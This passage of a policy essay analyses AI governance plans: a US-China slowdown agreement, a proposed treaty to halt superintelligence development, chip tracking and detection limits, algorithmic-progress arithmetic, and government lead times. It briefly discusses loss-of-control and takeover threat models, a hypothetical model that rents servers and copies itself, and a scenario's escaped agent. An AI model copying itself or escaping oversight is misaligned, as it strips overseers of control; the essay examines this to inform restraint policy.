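The United States and China also try to reduce the damage if their agreement fails. Companies build many new data centres during the slowdown, so a renewed race might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as the old one. In the scenario, the new American data centres are therefore built in Mongolia, next to China, and the new Chinese ones in Canada. Under this plan, called "mutually assured compute destruction", neither country could defend its data centres abroad, but each could destroy its own as it left. Both would then return to roughly the computing power they had before the deal, including an agreed reserve that each keeps in storage.

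### The odds of success

The authors consider their plan unlikely to happen. 80,000 Hours gives their estimates as 5 to 20 per cent for "Plan A (or something like it)", while Friedman's critical essay, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports 3 to 15 per cent. The first range may be higher because its wording is looser. Friedman's figure for the chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years is 48 per cent, close to the authors' rounded figure of 50 per cent.

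Even if governments adopt Plan A, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent, which the interview's summary compares to the odds in Russian roulette. He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse, and he thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues.

*Five counterintuitive insights* estimates a 95 per cent chance of a great future, but only for a slowdown that runs well for ten years. Suppose half of all agreements fail, and each failure leaves the world with the same 20 per cent chance as no slowdown. The overall chance would then be about 58 per cent. That figure is probably too low, since a deal that failed in its eighth year would still leave behind a lot of safety research. It could also be too high, if nobody destroys the chips and the race resumes with many more of them. Either way, much of the slowdown's value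 depends on the agreement lasting.

### The case for a full shutdown

Plan S, for "shut it all down", would extend the six-month halt of 2029 indefinitely. The best-developed version is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). States would track chips to enforce the treaty's limits on training. They would do most of the work of checking compliance, partly through their intelligence services, and an international body would coordinate them. The full restrictions would come at the end of a series of stages.

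The MIRI draft treaty differs most from Plan A in how it treats research. Plan A publishes nearly all research and relies on this openness to weaken the incentive to develop new methods, since a company gains little from an invention its competitors can copy at once. The treaty restricts dangerous research directly. It therefore does more to keep methods from getting cheaper, but governments would have to police what scientists work on as well as what happens in large data centers.

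In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a co-author of the draft compares AI development to driving towards a cliff without knowing where the edge is, and argues that the driver should brake now because waiting for better information means getting closer to the edge. The talk also draws on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons but kept access to nuclear power. Under the new agreement, countries would similarly keep access to existing AI.

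MIRI had compared a halt with other courses in a research agenda of May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which describes four scenarios:

- In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and later use them.
- In "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide.
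- In "Light-Touch", governments leave companies mostly alone, much as they do today.
- In "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow one another down by threatening to attack rival projects.

MIRI judged the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all four scenarios except the first. In that scenario, governments can prepare to restrict AI by building an off switch before they agree on when to use it. The other three scenarios overlap with Plans B, C and D, so the two groups largely agree on which courses to avoid, although they disagree about the best one.

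They disagree partly about how long an agreement can last. Kokotajlo expects a shutdown to collapse eventually and development to resume at full speed. He also worries that a secret project could overtake countries that have stopped completely, whereas under Plan A the open projects can move just fast enough to stay ahead. He accepts that a shutdown might be better at preventing a few people from gaining too much power, and says he might switch to Plan S if it proved more feasible and more stable.

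The other disagreement is about alignment. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose response thezvi quotes, calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. But he doubts that people and expert-level AIs working together would find the right answers. He thinks the honest conclusion of their research would probably be to back off from modern methods altogether, and that leaders would be unlikely to listen. If they did listen, they could still switch to Plan S, so Soares doesn't think attempting Plan A is hopeless.

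A time limit of one or two decades makes sense only if the research is likely to succeed within it. If Soares is right, Plan A takes the world to a dangerous level of capability and has to stop there anyway, with more powerful AIs to contain. If Kokotajlo is right, a shutdown uses up years of a fragile agreement and makes little progress on alignment. The six-month halt fits either view, since it would give governments time to build better monitoring before choosing between the two plans.

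### Assumed political will

Friedman mainly objects that a scenario can't test a policy if its writers assume the political change the policy needs. Both countries may fear a catastrophe and still disagree about who keeps the lead. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to research and time to catch up, the terms Washington is least likely to accept. If the United States kept a decisive lead, Beijing would see the agreement as a way to hold China back. Even if monitoring shows whether a country is complying, the country still needs a reason to continue.

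He also doubts that either government could carry out its side. An American president can't reorganise the AI industry alone, because companies own the data centres, Congress controls the budget, and the Senate has to approve treaties. China is good at directing industry but bad at independent auditing and honest disclosure. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all help make chips, and would want something in return for cooperating.

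A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a different political problem. A government frightened enough to make this deal might prefer to nationalise the AI companies. It would have legal powers to draw on, nationalisation would be a simple message for an angry public, and a candidate who promised it could win more support than one who offered an inspection regime. The scenario does not include nationalisation among the many paths it covers.

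Supporters reply that governments often do things that looked impossible two years earlier. thezvi mentions the lockdowns and cash payments of the Covid-19 pandemic and the White House's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model. Kokotajlo says that people in Washington know what is feasible now but can't predict what will be feasible after AI has changed more of the economy. He expects any success to involve a lot of improvisation, but thinks detailed plans improve the odds even when nobody follows them exactly. Greenblatt adds that a partial or badly run version would still help.

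These replies are good reasons to prepare a plan but weaker evidence that this agreement would emerge, since a shock can also push governments towards Plan B or a takeover of the companies. Sudden political will also doesn't shorten the time needed to develop verification systems. Friedman cites the project's own assessment that many essential systems don't exist yet, and that core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring either hasn't begun or is behind schedule. The scenario allows about three years to go from early prototypes to covering nearly all the world's AI chips. Friedman would start with narrower steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific catastrophic capabilities, and limited visits to declared civilian sites, and keep Plan A as a distant possibility.

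The technologist Ramez Naam, whom thezvi quotes, considers the danger invented and the controls authoritarian. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which supports the rules, answers that they exist so that both countries know where the chips are. Under the transparency plan, ordinary users could still run models that are behind the frontier without anyone keeping a record. But thezvi, who thinks superintelligence is probably close, concedes that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not going to arrive before 2050. In that case, the controls would have real drawbacks without preventing anything.

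### Disputes and bad decisions

The exposed data centres are meant to keep the peace, but Friedman thinks they could have the opposite effect. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because some weapons, such as those on submarines, would survive a first strike. A country that fears losing its data centres in Mongolia or Canada, however, has a reason to attack its rival's first, and a false alarm could lead it to do so needlessly.

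On the other side, *Five counterintuitive insights* argues that data centres far from the rival country would be easier to defend, so the two sides might fight over them, or one might keep its own and race ahead. If a country can wreck its own equipment before an enemy arrives, the enemy gains nothing by attacking. This is a reasonable answer to the danger of deliberate seizure, but a less convincing one to that of a false alarm. The threat may also become harder to believe over time, because by the mid-2030s most Americans in the scenario live on income that AIs produce, and a president would hesitate to destroy much of the machinery that produces it.

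The agreement could also fail even if every monitor works properly. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay that otherwise praises the plan, identifies the conduct of officials as its weakest link. The same writer's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* argues that one of the scenario's appendices shows how the people in charge can explain away evidence of danger. In *AI 2027*, the committee also has the warning memo when it votes to continue.

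The AI Futures Project shares this worry. In its transparency plan, it ranks poor decisions by governments and companies above secret projects as the most concerning way for Plan A to fail. This is its main reason for wanting almost all research published. If only a few officials see the evidence, they depend on the companies they regulate for advice. If outside scientists and rival firms see it too, somebody is more likely to notice a bad safety argument and object publicly. Officials can still ignore criticism, but doing so is politically riskier when the criticism is public.

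Kokotajlo thinks this openness is probably the part of the plan governments are least likely to adopt. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. If governments chose auditing instead, outside scientists would see much less of the evidence, and the decision to raise the ceiling would depend largely on the judgement of the auditors and the officials they report to.

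## Which options disappear as governments wait, and which remain?

Plan A begins while inspectors can still find nearly all the world's AI chips and before any AI can take over AI research. A government that starts later may have neither advantage. Barnett's *The Closing Window*, written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examines how waiting could leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later decided to. It does not address whether they should.

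### What governments would need to be able to do

The restraint Barnett has in mind comes from a draft treaty he wrote with Scher and two other colleagues. Under the treaty, states would ban training runs above a compute threshold. They would move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into data centres where inspectors can monitor how the chips are used, and track new chips from the factory to those sites. They would also restrict research that would weaken the threshold, such as work on training one model across many small clusters. Each state would enforce the rules at home and let its rivals check that it does.

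*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes capping training runs at 10²⁴ operations and requiring inspectors' approval for any run above 10²². Monitoring would cover every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

The purpose is to stop anyone from training what Barnett calls a catastrophically dangerous model. He defines this broadly as a model that could cause a catastrophe itself, one that could substantially help to build such a model, or one that somebody could modify to do either. An AI that could automate AI research would therefore count, even if it never harmed anyone. The window could close when the first such AI appears, which might be well before any AI could do great damage directly.

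Governments that only want to slow AI down, or steer it towards safer methods, need nearly the same machinery, because they also have to know what is happening in the data centres. A government that relies on liability law, or on companies' reports on their own safety, needs much less of it and so loses less by waiting, but it also gets less safety.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

The fifteen developments on Barnett's list fall into four groups. The table gives his reversibility grades for them.

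| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Developers learn to fool chip monitoring | Existing chips spread out of sight; new chip production becomes untrackable | |
| Compute thresholds | | Training spreads across small clusters; research limits fail | Training methods improve; new kinds of AI need far less computation |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run and copy itself |
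| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; threats of enforcement are not believable | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries, or they go to war | |

The entries in the right-hand column all involve information. A government can confiscate a chip, but it can't make researchers forget a method or recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Most of the reversible entries are political decisions, which a later leader can change.

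A reversible development can still lead to an irreversible one. If China refused to admit foreign inspectors, a later Chinese government could reverse that decision. Until then, neither side could trust the other's limits on research, so the limits would fail and training methods would keep improving. Eventually somebody could train a catastrophically dangerous model with less computation than the threshold allows. Somebody might then release the model, and nobody could undo the release.

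Another chain begins with smuggled chips. A few thousand chips in scattered clusters may be harmless if each cluster is too small to train a dangerous model. But if researchers learn to train efficiently across slow connections, the owners can link their clusters and train such a model together. Untracked chips also make governments less willing to accept inspections, and when governments refuse inspections, the chips are harder to find.

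Barnett marks where one development may cause or worsen another, but he doesn't estimate how likely or strong these effects are. His table is so better suited to tracing what a loss could lead to than to predicting which loss comes first.

### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined which hardware controls would keep working as dangerous models need less computation. They divided the work into tracking new chips, monitoring known chips and finding hidden ones, of which only the last becomes unworkable.

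New chips are easy to track because so few firms make them, so a government could start fairly late and still succeed. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A government can also control chips it has already located, because inspectors can have a data centre's power cut if they can't tell what it is doing.

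Hidden chips are harder to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16 chips.

Satellites can spot a site with about 10,000 H100s because it draws 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. If the owner deliberately hides it, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice. But the 10,000-chip estimate comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

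The draft treaty would give states 120 days to find, register and consolidate every cluster above 16 chips. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

Delay makes this search bigger, because each year's sales can add to the hidden stock until governments track every new chip. After that, the stock stops growing, and governments have to search for it only once. Barnett cites an American criminal case over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, as well as legal sales to Chinese firms. He adds that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

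Old chips usually wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a government that started tracking late could wait for much of the hidden stock to disappear. During that wait, though, better methods for building models would make the surviving chips more capable of producing a dangerous one. If those methods cut the computation needed to a third each year, a chip that survives for four years could do the work that 81 such chips would have done at the start.

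### How long before a small cluster is enough?

An illustrative calculation shows how quickly better methods could defeat a limit on cluster size. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ operations today. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s can perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, so it falls short by a factor of 500. If methods improve by a factor g each year, the capability needs 10²⁶/gᵗ operations after t years. The cluster catches up when gᵗ reaches 500, which happens after

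t = ln(500) / ln(g) years.

This gives about 5.7 years if g is 3, 3.5 years if it is 6, and 1.5 years if it is 60. The same formula works for larger clusters, which would be illegal under the treaty but might escape detection. The costs in the table cover only the chips, at the 2025 price.

| Chips running for a year | Approximate cost | Shortfall today | Years to catch up at 3× | At 6× | At 60× |
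|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 500 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | $3 million | 80 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 8 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 8,000 | $250 million | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these assumptions, satellite detection fails before the legal limit of 16 chips does. A secret site with 8,000 chips could train the model today and would already be slightly too small for satellites to spot reliably, though only a state or a rich company could afford it. Within two years, a site with 1,000 chips would be enough even at the slowest of the three rates, and far more organisations could afford that.

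The three rates come from different kinds of evidence. An older study of models from 2012 to 2023 found that the computation needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many AI tests on a common scale and finds a sixfold fall a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers only models from 2023 to 2025, also counts the later stages of training, and finds a 16- to 60-fold fall a year. Critics in its online discussion think a few wasteful large models inflate this result. The author replies that progress also looks fast in groups of models that exclude them.

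Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates, which run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. It gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. For the 16-chip cluster, that means about 2.7 years, with a range from 1.6 to 9, so a government can't safely plan around any one date.

### What the calculation leaves out

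The 5.7-year estimate omits several factors that would slow the small cluster's catch-up. Much of the measured progress may come from a few inventions that help large training runs far more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over ten years with a gain of perhaps only 20-fold for very small runs of 10¹⁶ operations. A 16-chip cluster would work at a much larger scale, around 10²³ operations. Epoch AI calculates from the same results that progress at this scale was about 2.2-fold a year, which would lengthen the 5.7 years to nearly eight. But the 2.2-fold figure is a long extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations.

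The rate g also depends on what governments do. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models progress in methods as a by-product of investment in computing. If this is right, limits on large training runs would also slow the improvements that undermine those limits. The formula treats g as fixed, so it probably exaggerates how fast a restraint regime would weaken once in force. It is more informative about the years before restraint begins, when no limits are reducing g.

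Accounting for other omissions would shorten the wait. If ten clusters of 16 chips could train together without much waste, the shortfall would drop from 500-fold to 50-fold, and the wait at the threefold rate would drop from 5.7 years to 3.6. An owner could also run the cluster for longer than a year or use the chips more efficiently. Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic and higher utilisation, which gives one cluster about 5 × 10²³ operations a year and cuts the wait to 4.8 years.

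The owner might also be able to start from an existing model, since many capable models are free to download and improving one takes less computation than training one from scratch. The draft treaty therefore sets a stricter limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models. A 16-chip cluster would pass that limit in about six months, so restricting cluster size would not be enough to enforce it.

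Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. If the computation needed otherwise falls threefold each year, a similar invention would shorten the wait by 1.8 years, with little or no warning.

AI systems may themselves speed up the research. METR, an outside evaluator, found that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026; reported in Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the speed-up comes from better methods. If methods improved twice as fast, every waiting time in the table would halve.

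The starting figure of 10²⁶ is invented, but an error in it matters less than an error in g. If the capability needs ten times as much computation, the wait grows by only 2.1 years at the threefold rate and about seven months at the sixtyfold rate.

Compute thresholds already seem to be getting less effective. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A law covering only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would not have applied to those models.

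OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree not to pass a given level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss tracks capability more closely than a count of operations does, because it reflects better methods as well as more chips. However, Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit based on loss would also be harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips without access to a company's software but would need access to the training itself to check the loss.

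### Why use is harder to restrain than training

The regime described so far depends on stopping a dangerous model before anyone finishes training it. If someone does train one, governments have to control who runs it, and far more people have the equipment to run such a model than to train it.

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running it takes only a few. Inspectors would have about 2,000 clusters to watch if all the world's frontier AI chips were in clusters of 10,000, and more than 1.2 million if they were in clusters of 16. The largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is just enough to run a model the size of today's top open ones.

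To restrain use, inspectors would have to recognise forbidden work, such as weapons research or AI research, or confirm that each cluster ran only approved models. Either method would be more intrusive than checking for large training runs, and would have to include small clusters that the treaty does not currently cover.

A developer that deleted the model might be unable to prove it had done so. Even complete, tamper-proof records of the training wouldn't be enough, because, as Barnett notes, someone can sometimes reconstruct a model's weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use. The developer could do this more easily than any spy because it has the best access to its own chips.

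A model that could rent servers and copy itself to them would be even worse. Barnett cites a report by the research organisation RAND on how the world might shut down such a model, with options that included disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and switching off the internet. He thinks even these might not work, since some data centres have shielding.

The gap between the computing power needed to train a model and to use it could narrow, because recent models do better when they spend longer reasoning, which takes more computing power. If a model became dangerous only when it ran on thousands of chips at once, a thief with 16 chips would have a much weaker tool, and inspectors at the big data centres would still see most of the dangerous use. This would help least with a model that could improve training methods, because a small group could use it slowly to build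 something more efficient.

Scher and colleagues base much of their case against waiting on this asymmetry. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so a government that plans to stop development just before it becomes dangerous may stop it just after, and would then need a different and much harsher regime.

### Losing the politics

A government might keep all the technical means of restraining AI and still be unable to use them. As companies, armies and ordinary people come to rely on AI, everyone sees what they would lose through restraint, while the catastrophe it might prevent remains hypothetical. Investors who have paid for data centres in the expectation of better models would lose money if those models never came. Barnett also expects some people to oppose restraint because AI has helped to cure a disease, or because they have grown attached to an AI companion.

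Much of the disruption that restraint causes depends on when it begins. If a government acts before anyone has trained a dangerous model, it can let people keep everything they already use and forbid only future models, but if it acts afterwards, it may have to take away a model that hospitals and banks rely on.

AI companies have strong reasons to resist in either case, since their leaders tend to believe in the technology and stand to gain enormously from it. The companies already lobby against regulation, and their own products may make them more persuasive. Barnett mentions a news site, written by AI and apparently funded by an AI company, that tried to discredit the industry's critics. He rates this influence as reversible, since a legislature could limit lobbying or voters could turn against the companies. But while it lasts, it can make governments less willing to accept inspections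 and deepen society's dependence on AI, which would be harder to undo.

International politics could close off the option of an international agreement fastest. The United States and China now lead in AI and have many allies, so an agreement between them might bring in most other countries. If several more countries reached the frontier, or if fewer were willing to follow either power, many more would have to sign separately. A war between the two would end even basic diplomacy and give both militaries a reason to build stronger AI. Distrust alone need not prevent an agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties. Chatham House thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis, and points out that the United States has little incentive to constrain an industry it leads.

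### What a late government can still do

Governments that have waited too long to set up an orderly regime still have options, but all are expensive and most address only part of the problem.

The quickest option is an emergency order to a company, like the one that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. Such an order can't reach copies the company doesn't control, and it can cut off many harmless users. It also lets a president act before the legislature has debated the issue, which is dangerous if the emergency has no clear end. Courts may limit such powers, but not necessarily in time. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills, and the US Supreme Court ruled about two months later that he had no authority to do so.

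A government could go further and take over the chips or the companies. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could gather chips into monitored sites through eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with fair compensation. Their treaty wouldn't need this for large data centres, which could stay privately owned but be inspected. Full nationalisation would give one authority control of the safeguards and make it easier to keep models away from criminals.

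However, a government that owns the leading AI project will be tempted to use it to race other countries. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare the risks of an American national project with those of leaving companies mostly alone. They judge that the project would reduce the risk of misuse from high to low, leave the risk of losing control of AI high, and raise the risks of war and of lasting authoritarian rule from medium to high. Both advocate an international halt, but the trade-off they describe is plausible. A single secure project is harder for terrorists to steal from, but it is also more alarming to China and more useful to a president who doesn't want to leave office.

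Private control also concentrates power. Scher and colleagues think that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. Nationalisation might put that control under elected officials and courts, or it might combine it with command of the army and police. Nationalising late is riskier than nationalising early because officials take over a much more capable AI during an emergency, when few people can object.

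A country could also pause by itself, but only for about as long as its lead lasts. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a lead can last longer than it looks. In his model, a country six months behind initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so catching up takes 12 months. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it takes only 4.4 months. These numbers illustrate a mechanism and aren't measurements of the United States and China.

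A pause like this uses up the country's lead. That may be worthwhile if researchers use the months to find out whether a model is safe. Otherwise, the country resumes development with the same doubts and a rival that has caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China without wider enforcement would last longer, perhaps a couple of years, until developers elsewhere caught up.

If a dangerous model is already circulating, governments can try to monitor how people use chips. This might be tolerable in large data centres, since cloud companies already collect some information about their customers' work. Extending it to every small cluster would require registers of private equipment, searches, and perhaps checks on internet traffic. A government could also use the same system to learn what its opponents were working on. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers would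 be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

A simpler last resort is to switch the chips off. Inspectors from a rival country can verify that a building has no power without seeing anyone's data. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown of known sites reliable even when every more sophisticated method fails. But it would miss any chips that nobody had found, and it would stop all the useful work the others do. By the time a government needed a shutdown, much of the economy might depend on that work.

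Finally, a country can threaten to sabotage or attack rival AI projects. This needs no treaty and little trust, and it might slow everybody down. But Barnett and Scher argue that each country's projects must be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet open enough for other governments to monitor and disrupt them. They rate the risk of war as high. The threat also gets weaker with time. A government can watch and target a data centre with 100,000 chips, but if better training methods let developers spread those chips across a thousand shipping containers, both sabotage and inspection would become much harder.

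### How strong is the argument?

Barnett shows convincingly that some losses would be permanent. It is less clear that they will all happen soon, or that missing one opportunity means missing them all. Four of his fifteen developments are reversible and six are only difficult to reverse. A government that acts late could probably still track new chips, since a new chip industry takes decades to build. Governments could also slow further improvement of methods, even though he grades that development as almost impossible to reverse. This would not undo earlier losses, but it would prevent some later ones.

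His regime also makes the time left to act look shorter than it would to a less cautious government. He wants high confidence that nobody can train a catastrophically dangerous model, including models that are dangerous only because of what they might help to build. A government that would settle for delaying such a model by several years, or for limiting it to five organisations instead of five thousand, has more time. For that government, a million hidden chips would weaken the regime but wouldn't make it pointless.

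Political will may also grow while the technical options shrink, as one of Plan A's authors expects. Barnett accepts that job losses and criminal misuse could turn the public against further development. Waiting could therefore make restraint possible in a country where it is now politically hopeless. How much this helps depends on what alarms people. If it is a fairly weak AI, like the escaped agent in CFG's "Diplomacy" scenario, governments can still limit training. If it is the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, governments will have the support they lacked but far fewer ways to act on it.

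The hardest problem is that nobody knows when the points of no return will come. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, since they can't count on a warning. A sceptic could reply that the same ignorance would justify acting at any date, including ten years ago, and that a government can't restrict a technology every time an expert says it might soon be too late. This is a much stronger argument against a ban than against preparation. The steps Barnett recommends, such as locating chips and developing ways to monitor them, cost relatively little and don't stop anyone from training a model. If the point of no return is decades away, a government that took these steps will have wasted some money. To justify a ban with the same evidence, a government would also have to believe that passing the point unprepared would be far worse than giving up years of better AI.

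## How do government lead times compare with the speed of AI progress?

Even if no warning comes before a point of no return, a government can work backwards from a forecast. If a dangerous capability should arrive at date T, and a measure has a lead time of L, the latest safe starting date S is

S = T − L.

For a law, L includes the months between the signature and the first day on which companies must comply.

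### Counting back from a forecast

The calculation needs a capability and a date. Fully automating AI research is a sensible choice of capability, since Barnett's window may close as soon as an AI can do this.

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a fast forecast, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data, in the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In this forecast, Claude models lead the company's research by mid-2027, and full automation is plausibly near by the end of that year. Kokotajlo's median date is the end of 2028. The slow forecast used here, the end of 2035, is invented.

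The lead times come mostly from experience. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could enforce its rules for general-purpose models from August 2026, five years and four months later. California brought a frontier AI law into force about two years after its first bill, which failed. The US government announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the institute signed its first testing agreements with companies about ten months later, so a year is a fair guess for setting up a testing agency that relies on cooperation. For chip-monitoring devices, 80,000 Hours estimates one to two years.

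| Measure | Lead time | Latest start, fast forecast (end of 2027) | Latest start, Kokotajlo's median (end of 2028) | Latest start, slow forecast (end of 2035) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law at the EU's pace | 5 years 4 months | August 2022 | August 2023 | August 2030 |
| Law at California's pace | 2 years | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2033 |
| Testing agency | 1 year | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2034 |
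| Chip verification | 1 to 2 years | End of 2025 to end of 2026 | End of 2026 to end of 2027 | End of 2033 to end of 2034 |

If a government started work on a law in December 2026 and moved at California's pace, it would be about a year late under the fast forecast, barely in time under Kokotajlo's, and seven years early under the slow one. The chip figures understate the lead time because they cover developing the devices but not installing them. *AI 2040* allows about three years to go from early prototypes to monitoring nearly all the world's AI chips.

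A government that counts back from a median date also has only an even chance of being ready. To have a 90 per cent chance, it has to count back from the date by which the capability has a 10 per cent chance of arriving. If that date were the end of 2027, work on the two-year law should have started at the end of 2025, even though the median is a year later.

Lead times add up when one step has to wait for another. Suppose a legislature spends two years passing a law that creates an agency, which then spends a year hiring staff and two more years developing chip devices. The three steps take five years in sequence, but would take two if they all started together.

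### How quickly governments responded between 2021 and 2026

No single incident prompted the state laws, so the table below measures their lead times from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For several later measures, the warning was Mythos, a model that Anthropic released to a restricted group in April 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules, describes the model's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help.

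| Response | Warning | First official act | Date it first bound anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risky uses of AI; later ChatGPT | Commission proposal, April 2021 | February 2025 (banned uses); August 2025 (general-purpose models) |
| California SB 1047 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Bill, February 2024 | Never; veto in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Bill, January 2025 | January 2026 |
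| New York RAISE Act | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Bill, March 2025 | Due January 2027 |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Hundreds of state AI bills | House vote, May 2025 | Never; the Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| Order to Anthropic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Mythos, April 2026 | Executive order on voluntary testing, 2 June 2026 | 12 June 2026; ended 30 June |
| Request to OpenAI on GPT-5.6 | Mythos, April 2026 | Request, June 2026 | Never; OpenAI agreed to it |
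| Federal frontier AI bills | Mythos, April 2026 | Draft bill, 4 June 2026 | Not yet |
| Response to cryptographic weaknesses | Private disclosures by AI companies | Agency statements, 2 December 2026 | No new duty; a June order had set deadlines from 2030 |

Developers of general-purpose models first had duties under European law 32 months after ChatGPT appeared, and under California law after 37 months. New York's law will apply to them after 49 months. The EU already had a draft a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, but lost some of that lead because it had to rework the draft to cover generative AI. It has since postponed its rules for high-risk uses, most of which were due to apply in August 2026, to December 2027 and August 2028.

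Much of the delay came after legislators had passed the laws. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about three months after its introduction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and companies then had another year to prepare. In the EU, 26 months passed between the AI Act's adoption and the enforcement of its rules for general-purpose models. A government could save a year or more by shortening these periods, though companies would have less time to comply.

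The laws that passed also require the least of developers. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. None of the later state bills that CSIS compares has such a requirement. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly make developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, and both lost a proposed requirement to hire outside evaluators before the governors signed them. Illinois has since approved a law that does require outside evaluation. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI observes that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The two-year lead time therefore applies to transparency rules. No American legislature has yet passed a general law restricting frontier development, so such a law could easily take longer.

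The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have blocked most state AI rules for ten years, well beyond the dates in all but the slowest forecasts of AI progress. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The administration has kept trying to stop the states by other means, and in December 2025 it issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge their AI laws in court and put some of their federal funding at risk.

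### Why executive action is faster

The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 took effect within hours. Anthropic received it on a Friday and had switched off both models by late that night (Fortune, 2026). The department ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline.

The department could act this quickly because it used powers Congress had granted in 2018 over exports of sensitive technology. It is doubtful that those powers reach this far. According to Mayer Brown, the department had said for years in published opinions that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. One of Anthropic's customers sued, partly on the grounds that the department had exceeded its authority.

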